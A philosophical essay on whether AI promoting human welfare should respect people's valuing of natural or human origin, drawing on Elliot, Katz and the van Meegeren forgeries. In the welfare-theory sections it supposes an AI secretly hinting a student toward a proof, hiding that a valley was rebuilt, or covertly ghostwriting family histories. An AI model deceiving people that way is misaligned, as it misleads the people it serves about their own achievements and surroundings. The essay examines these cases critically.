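# Whether advanced AI should preserve values that rest on authentic human origin

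## What it means to value where things come from

People often care how a thing came about as well as what it is like. Many would refuse an identical-looking substitute for a forest that grew by itself, a letter in a grandmother's own words, or a theorem that a student worked out alone. Philosophers have argued about such preferences for decades, mostly over forged paintings and restored landscapes. The question is now practical because AI systems can supply convincing substitutes cheaply and on request. Should an AI whose task is to promote human welfare respect these preferences, satisfy them only in appearance, override them, or let them fade?

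Three offers from a capable AI make the question concrete. A mining company has dug up a valley, and the AI offers to rebuild it with the same slopes, stream bends and species in the same places, so that no ecologist could tell it had been rebuilt. A family wants a record of its own past, and the AI offers to write one from the letters and photographs, more accurate and readable than anything the family could write. A graduate student in mathematics has spent a year trying to prove a theorem, and the AI offers her the proof.

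The proof offer is already real. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, responded that he no longer expected to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". The valley offer is much older. In *Faking Nature*, Elliot (1982) imagined a company that wants to mine coastal dunes for rutile and promises to restore them afterwards. The company gives its promise as a reason to let it dig. In the valley, the damage is already done and the alternative to rebuilding is a hole in the ground, so the AI's offer is much more attractive than the company's.

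### Three forms of provenance value

A thing has provenance value when its value depends on how it came about as well as on what it is like now. If a perfect copy with a different history would be worth less, the original has provenance value. Scoville (2013), in *Historical Environmental Values*, contrasts "end-state" views, on which nature matters for properties such as complexity or diversity, with historical views, on which its particular past also matters. Someone with a purely end-state view can object to replacing a valley with an equivalent one only on practical grounds.

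People may value a thing because human beings made or did it, because it arose naturally, or because it is continuous with a particular past. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give an example of each: an original work of art, a wilderness that humans have left alone, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Continuity differs from human origin, since a dressmaker's perfect copy of the dress would be just as human in origin but would never have belonged to Diana.

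The three offers mix these forms. People may have loved the valley because it was natural, or because it was the same valley their parents walked in. The family history involves both human making and continuity. An AI's book could be all about the grandmother, but no relative would have chosen what to tell. The student's case involves a stricter form of human making, since she has to do it herself. If her supervisor handed her the proof, it would still have a human origin, but she would lose the same thing as if an AI had given it to her.

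Human origin and natural origin can also conflict. Elliot observes that people may value a city or a dam for the human achievement it represents, and a wild river because it exists independently of us. If volunteers replanted the valley by hand, without AI, the result would please someone who cares about human work but disappoint someone who wanted wilderness. According to *“Faking nature” revisited*, Eric Katz went further in a 1992 essay, arguing that whatever people produce in a restored landscape cannot have the original's value. So an AI that simply preferred human origin would misjudge the valley's value.

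Some people value signs of past human activity in a landscape, though. The essay *History and Value* describes a hillside where nineteenth-century quarry workers left boulders with plug-holes and a stretch of rusty narrow-gauge rail, and its author finds the place more beautiful for them. Such traces make the AI's offer to restore the valley "exactly" ambiguous. Returning it to its state before any human came would remove them, while returning it to the day before the mine opened would mean manufacturing copies. Scoville notes that most landscapes have several histories, human and natural, that point to different futures, and the AI would have to pick one.

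### Two distinctions about value

Something has instrumental value if it is a means to something else, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. The student's struggle with her theorem has instrumental value if it trains her. One researcher told Scientific American in 2026 that the work AI can feasibly automate is the work she would normally give to graduate students. She presumably gives it to them in part because they learn from it. The struggle has final value if it is worth something in itself, even if the student leaves mathematics the following week and never uses what she learned.

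A separate distinction concerns which properties the value depends on. Intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties, so a perfect copy would share it. If the valley is valuable for the variety of species in it, that value is intrinsic. Relational value depends on how the thing stands to something outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) includes Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, whose value another pen with the same nib would lack.

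Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that philosophers often conflate the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value with the distinction between final and instrumental value, and that they need to keep the two apart. Many writers, including Elliot, add to the confusion by using "intrinsic value" for what a thing is worth for its own sake, which is its final value. Provenance value is relational by definition, but philosophers dispute whether it can also be final, because some hold that only internal properties can make a thing valuable for its own sake.

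If origin matters only as a means, the AI may replace the original once it supplies the benefits that the origin provided. The student can get her training from other exercises, and the family can get accurate information from the archive. If origin matters for its own sake, no substitute fully makes up for the loss, but substitution may still be permissible. Elliot concedes that other considerations may outweigh the value of a natural history.

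### What each theory of welfare recommends

Someone has to settle what human welfare is before an instruction to promote it can decide the three offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist would tell the AI to rebuild the valley if walkers will enjoy it, and to write the family's history if the book will give more pleasure than the family would get from writing its own, including the evenings over old photographs. In the student's case, the answer depends on how she would feel, since the proof might relieve her or ruin her year. A hedonist also has to count discouragement like that reported in a survey of graduate students and postdocs, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger,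 Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese press report on the survey, 268 people replied, and more than three quarters of them said the speed of AI's progress was sapping their drive to do research.

But to a hedonist, origin matters only through what people believe about it. If walkers would feel cheated on learning that a machine laid the stream bed, the AI can prevent this by not telling them. It could go further with the student and give hints so subtle that she thinks she found the proof unaided. As long as they never learn the truth, a hedonist can't point to any loss.

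Hedonists can reply that people tend to get more pleasure from an activity when they are absorbed in it and think it worthwhile in its own right, and so recommend that they go on thinking it worthwhile. This gives the student a reason to care about finding proofs herself, but it seems to give the AI rather little reason to honor that care. She would break her absorption by aiming at her own pleasure, whereas an AI that aims at it for her does not break it in that way. The AI's main reason to honor her care is the risk that she finds out it hasn't, and a more capable AI can reduce that risk.

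Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, so it matters exactly what they want. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get that from a perfect illusion of having written one, which is how desire theorists answer Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies such illusions. So the AI has to find out what the student wants. If she wants to know whether the theorem is true, it should send her the proof. If she wants to prove it herself, the proof won't satisfy that desire, and if she wants to be the first to prove it, the AI has already made that impossible. The family may want a good book, or they may want to have written one. Nobody who wanted the valley unmined can have that any more. A rebuilt valley is at best their second choice, and some of them might prefer to let the land recover by itself.

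Elliot imagines someone secretly replacing a Vermeer with a perfect replica, so that the owner loses something of value without knowing it. A desire theorist can agree that this is a loss, provided the owner wanted a Vermeer and not just the look of one. The weakness of this view is that it depends on what people want. Elliot complains that preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy preferences as far as possible across everyone, protect nature only if people's preferences happen to favor it. Some desire theorists count only desires about a person's own life. The student's wish to find her proof clearly meets that condition, but a city dweller's wish that a valley she will never visit should stay wild probably does not.

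AI developers mostly work with some version of the desire theory. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains that efforts to align AI with human values tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of those values, and that many infer the preferences from choices. Philosophers and economists call these revealed preferences and contrast them with ideal preferences, the ones people would have if they were rational and informed. A tired family that accepts the AI's draft chapter every evening reveals a preference for convenience. On reflection, its members might much rather have written the book themselves, but their clicks don't show this. Li also mentions that preferences can adapt to constrained circumstances. People who have only known rebuilt valleys may not think to want another kind.

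Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people besides pleasure and satisfied desire. Knowledge and friendship are often on the list, and what the AI should do depends heavily on what else is. If the list includes achievement, meaning a worthwhile result that someone brings about through their own effort and competence, the AI has a reason to let the student look for the proof herself, since a proof sent to her in a message would not be her achievement. If the list includes understanding, the AI can do more to help. Madore (2026), in *Letter to a worried student*, calls understanding a human activity that computers cannot do for us, however well they solve problems. But a student can come to understand a proof that she did not find, and an AI could teach it to her.

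Small differences of wording matter too. William Frankena's list of goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, includes "power and experiences of achievement". Read literally, this counts the experience of achievement as a good, and an AI could produce that experience without the achievement. If the list includes achievement itself, the student who was skilfully hinted towards a proof is worse off than she believes. If it also includes knowledge, she is worse off still, because she is wrong about who found the proof. None of this entitles the AI to withhold a proof she asks for. A theory of what is good for people has no direct implications about when to interfere with them, and autonomy may well be on the list.

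The valley fits badly into all three theories. Frankena's list does not explicitly include wild nature, and a rebuilt valley could supply the beauty and the fresh air. An environmentalist may answer that the valley's value never lay in being good *for* anyone. Welfarists deny that such value ultimately matters. If they are wrong, an AI could promote welfare perfectly and still destroy something valuable, and a better theory of welfare would not prevent this.

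### Two meanings of "preserve"

Preserving a value can mean acting in line with a value that people hold, as the AI does when it withholds the proof because the student wants to find it. It can also mean keeping people attached to the value, for instance by bringing up the next generation of students to want to find proofs themselves.

Honoring people's wish for human origin is different from keeping that wish alive, and an AI could do either without the other. Suppose it honors every living mathematician's wish for human-made proofs, but children grow up with instant proofs and never form that wish. The AI has frustrated nobody, yet the value is gone. Or suppose it campaigns for families to write their own histories and then secretly ghostwrites most of them, so that people still value writing their own while the AI violates that value daily.

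Theories of welfare also disagree about whether an AI should keep people caring about origins. A hedonist has no reason to do so if people would be just as happy without it. A desire theorist who simply adds up satisfied desires has a worse problem. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which is free and easy to satisfy. On a simple count, taking the drug improves a life. An AI would likewise improve people's lives by replacing their desire for untouched valleys, which it cannot make, with a desire for rebuilt ones, which it can. Desire theorists can avoid this conclusion by giving priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, or by not crediting the AI for satisfying desires it planted. An objective list theorist can say more directly that people who stop caring about achievement are worse off for it. But keeping people attached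 to a value means shaping what they want, and an AI needs a justification for that beyond what it needs to act on the wants they already have.

Several kinds of evidence bear on different questions about what the AI should do. Philosophical arguments can show whether it makes sense to value a thing for its history and whether that preference survives scrutiny of its causes, but not how many people have it. Experimenters can keep an item the same, change only what they tell people about its maker, and measure the change in rating, known as the label effect. This isolates a cause of the preference but doesn't settle whether the preference is justified. Surveys and prices indicate how common these preferences are and what people will give up for them. Reports from communities that AI has entered show how a practice changes over time, usually without a comparison group. Formal models can establish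 whether a designer could write a concern for history into an AI's goals, and developers' documents show what companies have so far asked of their systems.

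## Arguments from restored nature

The example of the mining company that promises to rebuild the dunes came from a real dispute over whether companies should be allowed to mine beach sand on Fraser Island, off the Queensland coast. Australia's deputy prime minister, Doug Anthony, suggested that mining could resume once the public knew more about the companies' reclamation work. But a commission of inquiry said that even if the plants grew back on every mined site, mining would forever destroy the impression of "a wild, uncultivated island refuge". Elliot set out to show that such a position is rational, not just sentimental or obstinate.

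### Elliot's argument

Robert Elliot's "Faking Nature" (1982) argues against the restoration thesis, the claim that recreating a destroyed natural area can give back its full value. Elliot assumes a restoration so complete that even a close inspection would not reveal that anyone had mined there. This was unrealistic in 1982, but it is the right assumption for a very capable AI.

Elliot concedes that the thesis seems to hold if the dunes matter only for their variety of species, striking rocks or fine trees, since an engineer could in principle supply all of these. An opponent of the mine therefore has to name something an engineer cannot supply. Elliot names naturalness, by which he means roughly that humans have not modified the place. No one can restore naturalness, because restoring it would modify the place again.

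The engineer replies that if the two landscapes are exactly alike, down to the smallest detail, they must be equally valuable. Elliot answers that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether only a difference in present properties can make one thing worth more than another. He then offers three cases in which origin seems to affect value.

In one of Elliot's examples, the local council wants to lay sewer pipes where a sculpture stands in his garden. The sculpture is too fragile to move, so the council's engineer offers to destroy it and put up a replica that no expert could tell from the original. Elliot might think the replica better than nothing, but he would not accept it as full compensation, and the original's price is only part of the reason. In another example, someone promises him a Vermeer for his birthday and gives him an exact replica of one that no longer exists. He is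 still disappointed when told that there is no difference. In a third, he treasures a delicate carving until he learns that it was made from the bone of a person killed for the purpose, and then he no longer values it as he did, although the carving itself has not changed.

These cases make it hard to dismiss caring about origins as a confusion, but they give weaker support for valuing wild nature in particular. The replica Vermeer lacks a particular person's work, whereas the rebuilt dunes lack freedom from human work. The carving repels Elliot because of a murder, which shows that a wrong in an object's history can spoil it, but a landscape can be man-made without anyone having been wronged. Someone could agree with him about all three objects and still care equally for planted and wild forests.

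Elliot anticipates one version of this worry. Judging a painting involves judging what the painter intended, but nature has no intentions, so a preference for real nature over a good replica might seem to be a mere feeling with no rational basis. In reply, he describes a stand of mountain ash he had long admired for its straight, evenly spaced trees. He valued it less after learning that people had planted it to replace a burnt forest, which explained the uniformity. His response depended on what he believed about the forest, so better information could correct it.

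However, a more expert observer would have noticed signs of the trees' origin in this story. Elliot advises environmentalists to argue mainly that restorations fail in practice, because that argument appeals to people with quite different values. A capable enough AI would make restorations succeed, leaving environmentalists with the claim that origin matters even when nobody can detect it.

### John and the super-technologist

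Elliot defends that claim with three stories about John, who loves wilderness. In the first, a "utilitarian-minded super-technologist" captures John and plugs him into an experience machine that simulates a long hike through spectacular country. In the second, abductors release him among synthetic gum trees in an artificial breeze, and he is thrilled. In the third, he walks through a living forest that he takes to be ancient, although people replanted it after strip-mining. Elliot thinks John gets less than he wants every time. The living forest is worth incomparably more than the plastic one, but John would value it even more if people had not made it.

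The captor is more like an AI with a badly chosen goal than a villain. He understands John's tastes very well and uses that knowledge to please him. An AI that judged its work by how satisfied John reported being would count all three stories as complete successes. A better model of John's tastes would not correct the goal, because the captor wants John to have certain experiences, while John wants the world to be a certain way. A more capable AI could move from the machine to plastic trees and then to a living forest, but on Elliot's view it could never give the forest the natural origin that John also wants.

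John is also deceived in every story, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose he had read about the mine on a sign at the edge of the replanted forest. He might enjoy his walk and still wish he were somewhere older, but he could hardly complain that anyone had deceived him. On Elliot's view, the forest would be worth the same with or without the sign. So the stories support both the conclusion that an AI should not pass off restored land as wild and the separate conclusion that restored land is worth less. The first is much easier to accept, because it requires only that John cares about the difference, whether or not he is right to.

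Elliot adds a variant in which the forest grows back by itself. John then has less reason to complain, although the new forest still lacks the old one's continuity with the past. Judged only by naturalness, then, it would be better to leave a mined valley alone than to rebuild it, even if it stayed bare for decades.

### What Elliot concedes

Elliot treats naturalness as one value among others, and he accepts that natural things can be bad. Disease is natural, and a volcanic eruption can leave a landscape worse than it was. Turning an "utterly barren, ecologically bankrupt landscape" into a richer one may be a good thing. Restored land keeps whatever value lies in its trees and animals, and the loss of naturalness need not rule out the mine, because other values can outweigh it.

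Elliot also considers the objection that a national park is itself an artifact, since only laws and boundaries keep it wild. He answers that these measures protect what is in the park without producing it, and that the park's continuity with the past survives. By this reasoning, an AI could preserve the value a forest has because of its origin by keeping bulldozers out, but not by rebuilding the forest afterwards. Elliot's distinction between preventing damage and repairing it does not settle the case of an AI that stayed inside the boundary permanently, adjusting water levels and treating sick trees before they died.

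Elliot refined this view in a 1997 book, also called *Faking Nature*. According to Scoville, the book treats natural origin as "value-adding", meaning that it raises the worth of other good properties but isn't necessarily valuable by itself. On this view, if two islands have equally complex ecosystems but one evolved and the other was made by people, the evolved one is worth much more. Elliot left open that a restored place could match the original if it had some very valuable feature that the original lacked. Scoville also points out that Elliot allows, in apparent contradiction to the rest of the book, that restored land might eventually regain its earlier value, which would make the loss temporary, as the mining company had claimed.

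### Katz on artifacts and domination

Eric Katz judges restoration more harshly than Elliot, who holds that a rebuilt valley has lost one source of its value. Katz thinks it is a different kind of thing. In *Anne Frank's Tree* (2015), he argues that artifacts exist only because someone wanted them for a purpose, while natural things have no such purpose and owe much of their value to their freedom from human control. Because restorers decide what an area should become and then bring it about, Katz concludes that they produce an artifact, or at best a hybrid with natural things in it. He calls it a "big lie" to describe the product as restored nature.

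Katz also charges that restoration dominates nature. He thinks of nature as autonomous, rather like a person who can develop according to an internal logic, and of restoration as one more attempt to master it. Better technique doesn't change Elliot's complaint, but it strengthens Katz's because it leaves less to chance, and an AI that could put back every stream bend would leave almost nothing to chance.

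Some restoration projects make the charge plausible. Teaching notes on *Further Adventures in the Case against Restoration*, a 2012 paper by Katz, describe a project in Illinois that used fire, saws and herbicide to clear young trees, including native species, to create an oak savanna. Critics replied that the area had probably not been savanna before European settlement and that the young trees were a healthy recovery from grazing. If the critics were right, the restorers were destroying something more natural than what they were creating.

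Domination is hard to pin down as a general objection, though, because dominating a person means overriding their wishes, and a valley has no wishes about how its stream bends. The objection may instead be to the attitude of the people doing the work. Katz comes close to saying this when he writes, "The issue is not what we do. It is what our actions mean."

His practical advice is much milder than his language. In *The Big Lie* (1992), he wrote that Exxon should clean up and restore the Alaskan land and waterways it had harmed. After Hurricane Sandy struck Fire Island, New York, where he owns a home, he supported rebuilding the dunes with light methods such as snow fencing and opposed a permanent sea wall. He compares restoration to dealing with a stain on a carpet. It may be necessary, but preventing the stain would have been far better.

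### Objections to Elliot and Katz

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with forgery. He separates malicious restorations, which people undertake to justify harm to nature, from benevolent ones, which are more like repairing a damaged painting. By this test, the company's promise about the dunes is malicious, while the AI's offer to rebuild the valley is benevolent. Light is surely right that the first deserves more suspicion. But his distinction concerns the reasons for restoring, and a malicious restoration and a benevolent one could have identical results. The distinction is therefore much more useful for deciding whether the AI should rebuild the valley than for judging whether the rebuilt valley would be worth as much as the old one.

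A benevolent restorer can also make malicious restoration easier. Once people know that an AI can rebuild valleys, the next company to submit an application will cite the AI's last success, whatever the AI's motives were.

According to Katz, Light also argues that restoration can free natural processes from earlier interference and that the work can reconnect people with nature. In *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, King (2019) similarly describes restoration as collaboration with other species. Katz replies that giving people good experiences through the work is not the same as restoring nature. Whether or not Katz is right, the argument from participation gives little support to having an AI restore a valley overnight, since volunteers would have no part in the work.

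The philosopher Yeuk-Sze Lo disputes the idea that restored things are artifacts. She points out that restoration need not serve human ends, since people might replant bamboo for the sake of pandas. Katz replies that the real beneficiaries are people who like to see pandas. *Herding Katz*, a recent paper on rewilding, finds his support for this "extremely thin", since someone may simply think that restoring the bamboo is right. Lo also asks whether medical treatment turns patients into artifacts. Katz accepts that a woman with a pacemaker is somewhat more artifactual than a woman with her original heart, but he considers the human case irrelevant because humans differ from the rest of nature. Nobody thinks that a pacemaker makes a patient less valuable, however, so he needs a further reason why a little engineering should make a valley less valuable.

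Lo's most relevant objection for a perfect restorer is that restorers copy a pattern that evolved rather than design one. Katz answers that someone who assembles an ordinary bookcase from printed instructions is following a design, however unoriginal. Both seem partly right, since an AI would plan every step of rebuilding the valley but would not have chosen where the stream bends. A person who dislikes seeing human taste imposed on every landscape has less to object to in such a valley than in a landscaped park.

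Steven Vogel objects more radically that no independent nature is left to restore or to fake. Humans have altered practically every place on earth, if only through the climate. They are also products of evolution, so on his view their technology is as natural as anything else. He adds that artifacts have a wildness of their own, because they always behave to some extent in ways their makers did not plan. Scoville (2023), in *On the Concept of Independent Nature*, answers that independence comes in degrees. People have modified New York City far more than they have modified a wildlife preserve, and a defender of independent nature needs only this kind of difference.

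To measure the degrees, Scoville borrows a test from the philosopher Jan Deckers. The test is how closely a thing's development resembles the way it could plausibly have developed without human influence. Wild animals that adapt to a warming climate may do well on it, since they might have adapted similarly to natural warming, while cows that farmers have bred for maximum milk do badly.

The test is awkward for Elliot because a perfectly rebuilt valley, left to itself, would presumably develop much as the original would have. It would therefore count as highly natural even if a machine had laid it out last year. Scoville argues similarly against Katz's claim that restored areas can never be natural. He grants, however, that restoration changes a place's history, and that on Elliot's theory this is enough to reduce the place's value.

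*Herding Katz* names two senses of "natural" used in this section. A forest's diachronic wildness is its own uninterrupted development over time, and felling the forest ends it permanently. Its synchronic wildness is its present freedom from human control, which people can increase by replanting the forest and then leaving it alone. The paper borrows Simon Hailwood's comparison of rewilding to releasing a captive, who cannot recover the lost years but becomes much freer. Katz's preferred example is the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch reserve on land that engineers reclaimed from the sea in the 1960s. Its managers have introduced horses and cattle, fed starving animals in lean winters and culled others. A more capable AI could manage such a reserve more smoothly, but that would not make it wilder.

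John O'Neill, Alan Holland and Light propose dropping the emphasis on naturalness. They would instead ask what best continues the story of a place, including its human history. This approach suits farmland and old quarries better than Elliot's view does. Scoville objects that it is far too permissive, since a defender of industrial farming could justify it with a stirring story about human ingenuity. He concludes that history matters but that decisions also need other standards, such as ecological health.

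Showing that a place is natural does not show that its naturalness is valuable, and Scoville thinks no definition of nature can close that gap. In his 1997 book, Elliot called the value of nature "a brute value fact", one that he could draw attention to but not explain further. That may be enough for readers who share his reaction to the sculpture and to John's forest, but he gives others little reason to agree.

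### Offsets and "dire wolves"

Biodiversity offsets apply the restoration thesis by counting habitat gains against habitat losses. A developer who destroys habitat in one place pays to create, restore or protect habitat in another. Under a law that took effect in England in 2024, many developers must leave biodiversity at least 10 percent higher than before development, measured in units that reflect a habitat's size, type and condition. Such restorations look malicious by Light's test, even when everyone involved means well, because they serve to justify the harm.

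Elliot's argument implies that a newly made meadow is worth less than an old wild one with the same score. It gives less reason to object to offsets that protect an existing wild forest, since that forest already has the right history, but these offsets gain nothing if nobody was going to cut the forest down. Neither kind of offset replaces a particular meadow for people who grew up beside it and are attached to it.

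English planning policy classes some habitats, including ancient woodland and sand dunes, as irreplaceable. It defines these as habitats that would be technically very difficult, or very slow, to recreate. An AI that could recreate them quickly would make them replaceable by that definition. Anyone who also wants to protect the habitats' history would have to add it to the definition.

De-extinction raises the same questions about animals. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than ten thousand years ago. Guided by ancient DNA, it had edited gray wolf cells at twenty sites in the genome and used dogs as surrogate mothers. The pups are far from perfect copies, so the easiest objection is that they are gray wolves with a few dire wolf traits. Elliot's reasoning would apply even to an animal with the complete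 dire wolf genome, because it would not descend from dire wolves.

In his reply to Lo, Katz ranks gray wolves by how much technology went into their return, from wolves that wander in from Canada, through captive-bred wolves, to clones. Edited wolves would presumably come after the clones. Scoville similarly calls Herman, a bull that scientists engineered with a human gene to change the milk of his female offspring, highly unnatural. But Ronald Sandler and colleagues, whom *Herding Katz* quotes, point out that once Katz accepts degrees of naturalness, even a designed organism could have some natural value. A pack that hunted and bred for generations without keepers would be wild in its present life, whatever its origin, unlike pups that keepers raise in a fenced preserve.

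The announcement also revived the political worry behind Elliot's paper. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, welcomed it and suggested that de-extinction could become a foundation of species conservation. If officials think extinction is reversible, they have less reason to prevent it.

### An AI that could restore perfectly

Elliot's cases show that a person can coherently regard a perfect copy of a valley as worth less than the original, though not that everyone must. An AI acting for people who feel this way should record which land it has rebuilt and tell anyone who wants to know, because neither a more accurate restoration nor silence about the work would meet their objection.

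An AI advising on a proposed mine should not treat its skill at restoration as full compensation for the damage. Better technique reduces the ecological damage but not the loss of natural origin. None of these philosophers says how large that loss is, so the AI would still need to find out how much the people affected care about natural origin and what they would give up for it.

Once the valley is gone, Elliot's argument gives no reason to leave a poisoned pit, so the choice is what to put there. If people mainly want a place free from human control, the AI should get the soil and water working again and withdraw, even though the result may not look much like the old valley. If they miss the valley where their parents walked, they may want every bend of the stream back, and the AI would have to control far more of the landscape.

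## Arguments from forged art

Elliot compared a restored landscape to a replica Vermeer because most people already think a replica is worth less than the original. Philosophers of art disagree about why. Their standard example is the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, whose forged Vermeers fooled leading experts.

The philosopher Denis Dutton retells van Meegeren's story in *Artistic Crimes* (1979). Critics had dismissed van Meegeren's own paintings, and he planned to take revenge by forging a Vermeer, waiting for them to praise it, and then telling them who had painted it. He collected old canvases, crushed lapis lazuli for pigment, and used only badger-hair brushes so that no modern bristle would expose the forgery. In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*. Abraham Bredius, an authority on Dutch painting, called it "the masterpiece of Johannes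 Vermeer of Delft". The picture made so much money that van Meegeren did not confess and instead painted more forgeries.

One of the false Vermeers went to Hermann Göring, and after the war the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren as a collaborator. According to the New Statesman (2021), he spent six weeks in jail before saying he had painted it himself, and nobody believed him. He painted a new picture, *Jesus among the Doctors*, to show investigators his methods. He received a one-year sentence and died of a heart attack in December 1947.

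Van Meegeren's confession did not physically change *Emmaus*, which raises the question of what was wrong with a painting that visitors had admired for years and might have gone on admiring if he had kept quiet. AI raises a similar question. In *Forging Artistic Value*, Hyde (2024) separates identical copies from new works with a false history, and *Emmaus* was a new work. An image generator asked for an unknown Vermeer produces much the same kind of thing, except that its image can be honestly labeled.

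### Looks and originality

Lessing (1965), in *What is wrong with a forgery?*, argued that being a forgery does not make a picture aesthetically worse. On his view, a picture's beauty depends on how it looks, so *Emmaus* was as beautiful after the confession as before. The novelist Arthur Koestler thought people were confused or snobbish if they prized an original drawing but had no interest in a reproduction they could not tell from it.

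Lessing did think the forgery lacked originality. By originality he meant what an artist's or a school's whole output had added to art at the time, not the novelty of a single canvas. Vermeer's way of painting added something in the seventeenth century, but van Meegeren added nothing by imitating it in the twentieth. This concedes a good deal to people who care about origins, because originality in this sense depends on who made a picture and when, so even a perfect copy would lack it. Lessing denied only that originality is part of a picture's beauty. Hyde similarly distinguishes aesthetic value, which comes from how a work looks or sounds, from artistic value, which can also come from its history and meaning.

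A lack of originality does not distinguish forgeries from other works. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, imagines that Georges Braque had passed off his Cubist paintings as Picasso's to get a better price. They would have been forgeries even though their style suited their date. Some honest contemporary artists, on the other hand, work in old styles to comment on the history of art. Lessing may be right that van Meegeren's pictures lacked originality, but that lack is not what made them forgeries.

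### Learning to see a difference

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman imagined someone looking at an original and a copy that he cannot tell apart, although he knows which is which. Goodman argued that this knowledge already makes an aesthetic difference to him. It is evidence that there may be a difference he could learn to see, it makes his looking now a form of training to see it, and it changes what he looks for.

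In *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, Robert Hopkins explains the argument using van Meegeren's fake Vermeers. While experts thought the fakes were genuine, they judged each newly discovered Vermeer against a group that already contained van Meegerens. After the confession they could group the fakes separately, and the differences became so plain that amateurs now see them. Irvin mentions the limp hands and the light from inconsistent directions. The experts could see these differences because they had learned which pictures to compare, not because their eyesight had improved.

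Goodman claimed only that a forgery differs from an original, not that it must be worse. A copy can even be better. Hyde thinks Rembrandt's copy of a painting by Pieter Lastman is better than the original.

If nobody could ever learn to tell the copy from the original, the viewer's looking would not be training for anything. Goodman replied that no one can establish by looking that the two will never be told apart, so anyone who claims this is relying on something other than how the pictures look. His reply is a problem for people who think that looking settles every aesthetic question, but it does not explain how two perfect duplicates would differ. His argument therefore gets weaker as copying gets better, which is a serious limitation if the copyist is a very capable AI.

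Goodman also distinguished autographic arts, such as painting, from allographic arts, such as poetry. Shusterman's *Goodman on the Work of Art* explains that in an autographic art, even an exact duplicate is not authentic unless it has the right history. Poetry is allographic, so anyone who copies the words correctly has the poem. If an AI replaced a grandmother's letters with accurate transcripts, the family would keep everything she wrote but lose the sheets she wrote on. Even in poetry, though, someone can pass off a new poem as Keats's. An AI would do the same if it wrote new letters in the grandmother's style and presented them as hers.

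### Art as performance

Dutton describes a listener, Smith, who is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*, especially by the pianist's speed. A friend then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and that engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the recording sounds the same. Dutton thinks this reaction is reasonable, because Smith had been listening to what he took to be a pianist's remarkable feat.

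Dutton holds that every work of art is the result of a performance, even a painting that nobody watched being made. A fifteenth-century Italian painter of the Madonna had to give her a red robe and a blue cloak, which are hard to harmonize. Perugino draped the cloak over her knees and added a green shawl with red and yellow stripes. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colors but can't see that Perugino was solving a problem.

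In Dutton's view, then, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents what someone achieved. This can happen even when the work is credited to the right person, as when a musician announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed beforehand. Dutton grants that van Meegeren's convincing imitation of seventeenth-century painting was a considerable achievement, but a different one from Vermeer's.

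Irvin doubts that a harder performance makes a better work. She imagines a painter with failing sight who works through a small magnifying glass and has to remember the fine detail of the rest of the canvas. If two parts of her painting clash in style, we may blame her less, but the clash is still a flaw. This seems right, and it limits what Dutton can conclude. Knowing how a picture was made can change how we should understand it and how much we should admire its maker, but it does not follow that a picture is worse because it was made easily.

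Gregory Currie, in *An Ontology of Art* (1989), and David Davies, in *Art as Performance* (2004), go further than Dutton and identify the work with the creative act itself. For Currie, a work is a type of act in which an artist arrives at a certain structure by a certain "heuristic path", roughly the influences, problems and decisions that led the artist to it. Two artists on different planets who took the same path to the same structure would have created the same work. For Davies, a work is one particular performance, and the canvas gives viewers access to it. On either view, van Meegeren could not have created a work of Vermeer's, even if his canvas had matched one exactly, because he would have done something different from what Vermeer did.

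If the work is the act, as Currie's theory holds, a perfect copy of a Vermeer can give a viewer access to the work just as well as the original canvas can. Currie accepts this surprising consequence. On this view, Elliot's disappointed birthday guest missed out on a relic, but on nothing of artistic importance. So a theory can make history central to art and still give an AI little reason to preserve the original object.

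The obvious objection to both theories is that people can look at paintings, hang them on walls and steal them, but can't do any of this to an act. Davies answers that a theory of what artworks are should fit the way critics evaluate them, and critics evaluate what artists did. But Dutton can explain this practice more simply by saying that the work is the painted canvas and that part of its value depends on how the artist produced it.

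### Deception and loss of value

Van Meegeren lied to his buyers, and his pictures also lacked something the buyers wanted. To separate these complaints, suppose that he had signed *Emmaus* with his own name in 1937 and explained how he made it. Nobody could have accused him of dishonesty, but the picture would still have lacked the value that a real Vermeer has for people who want to see what Vermeer did.

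Deception does harm of its own, and not only to buyers. Irvin argues that an undetected forgery distorts how people understand the artist's real works, and much other art, because they learn to see partly by comparing pictures. Removing the fake doesn't immediately undo what they learned from it. Many unlabelled AI pictures in seventeenth-century style could do similar damage. Irvin adds that a forgery can help train people's eyes once they know it is a forgery.

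Even Lessing can condemn the forger's deception, because people who pay for a Vermeer should get one. So the case against an AI passing off its work as human doesn't depend on who is right about the value of art.

Disclosure doesn't always make a work less valuable. Hyde calls *Emmaus* a "famous fake" with its own place in the history of art. Van Meegeren's own paintings rose in price after he became known as a forger, and his son Jacques then forged them.

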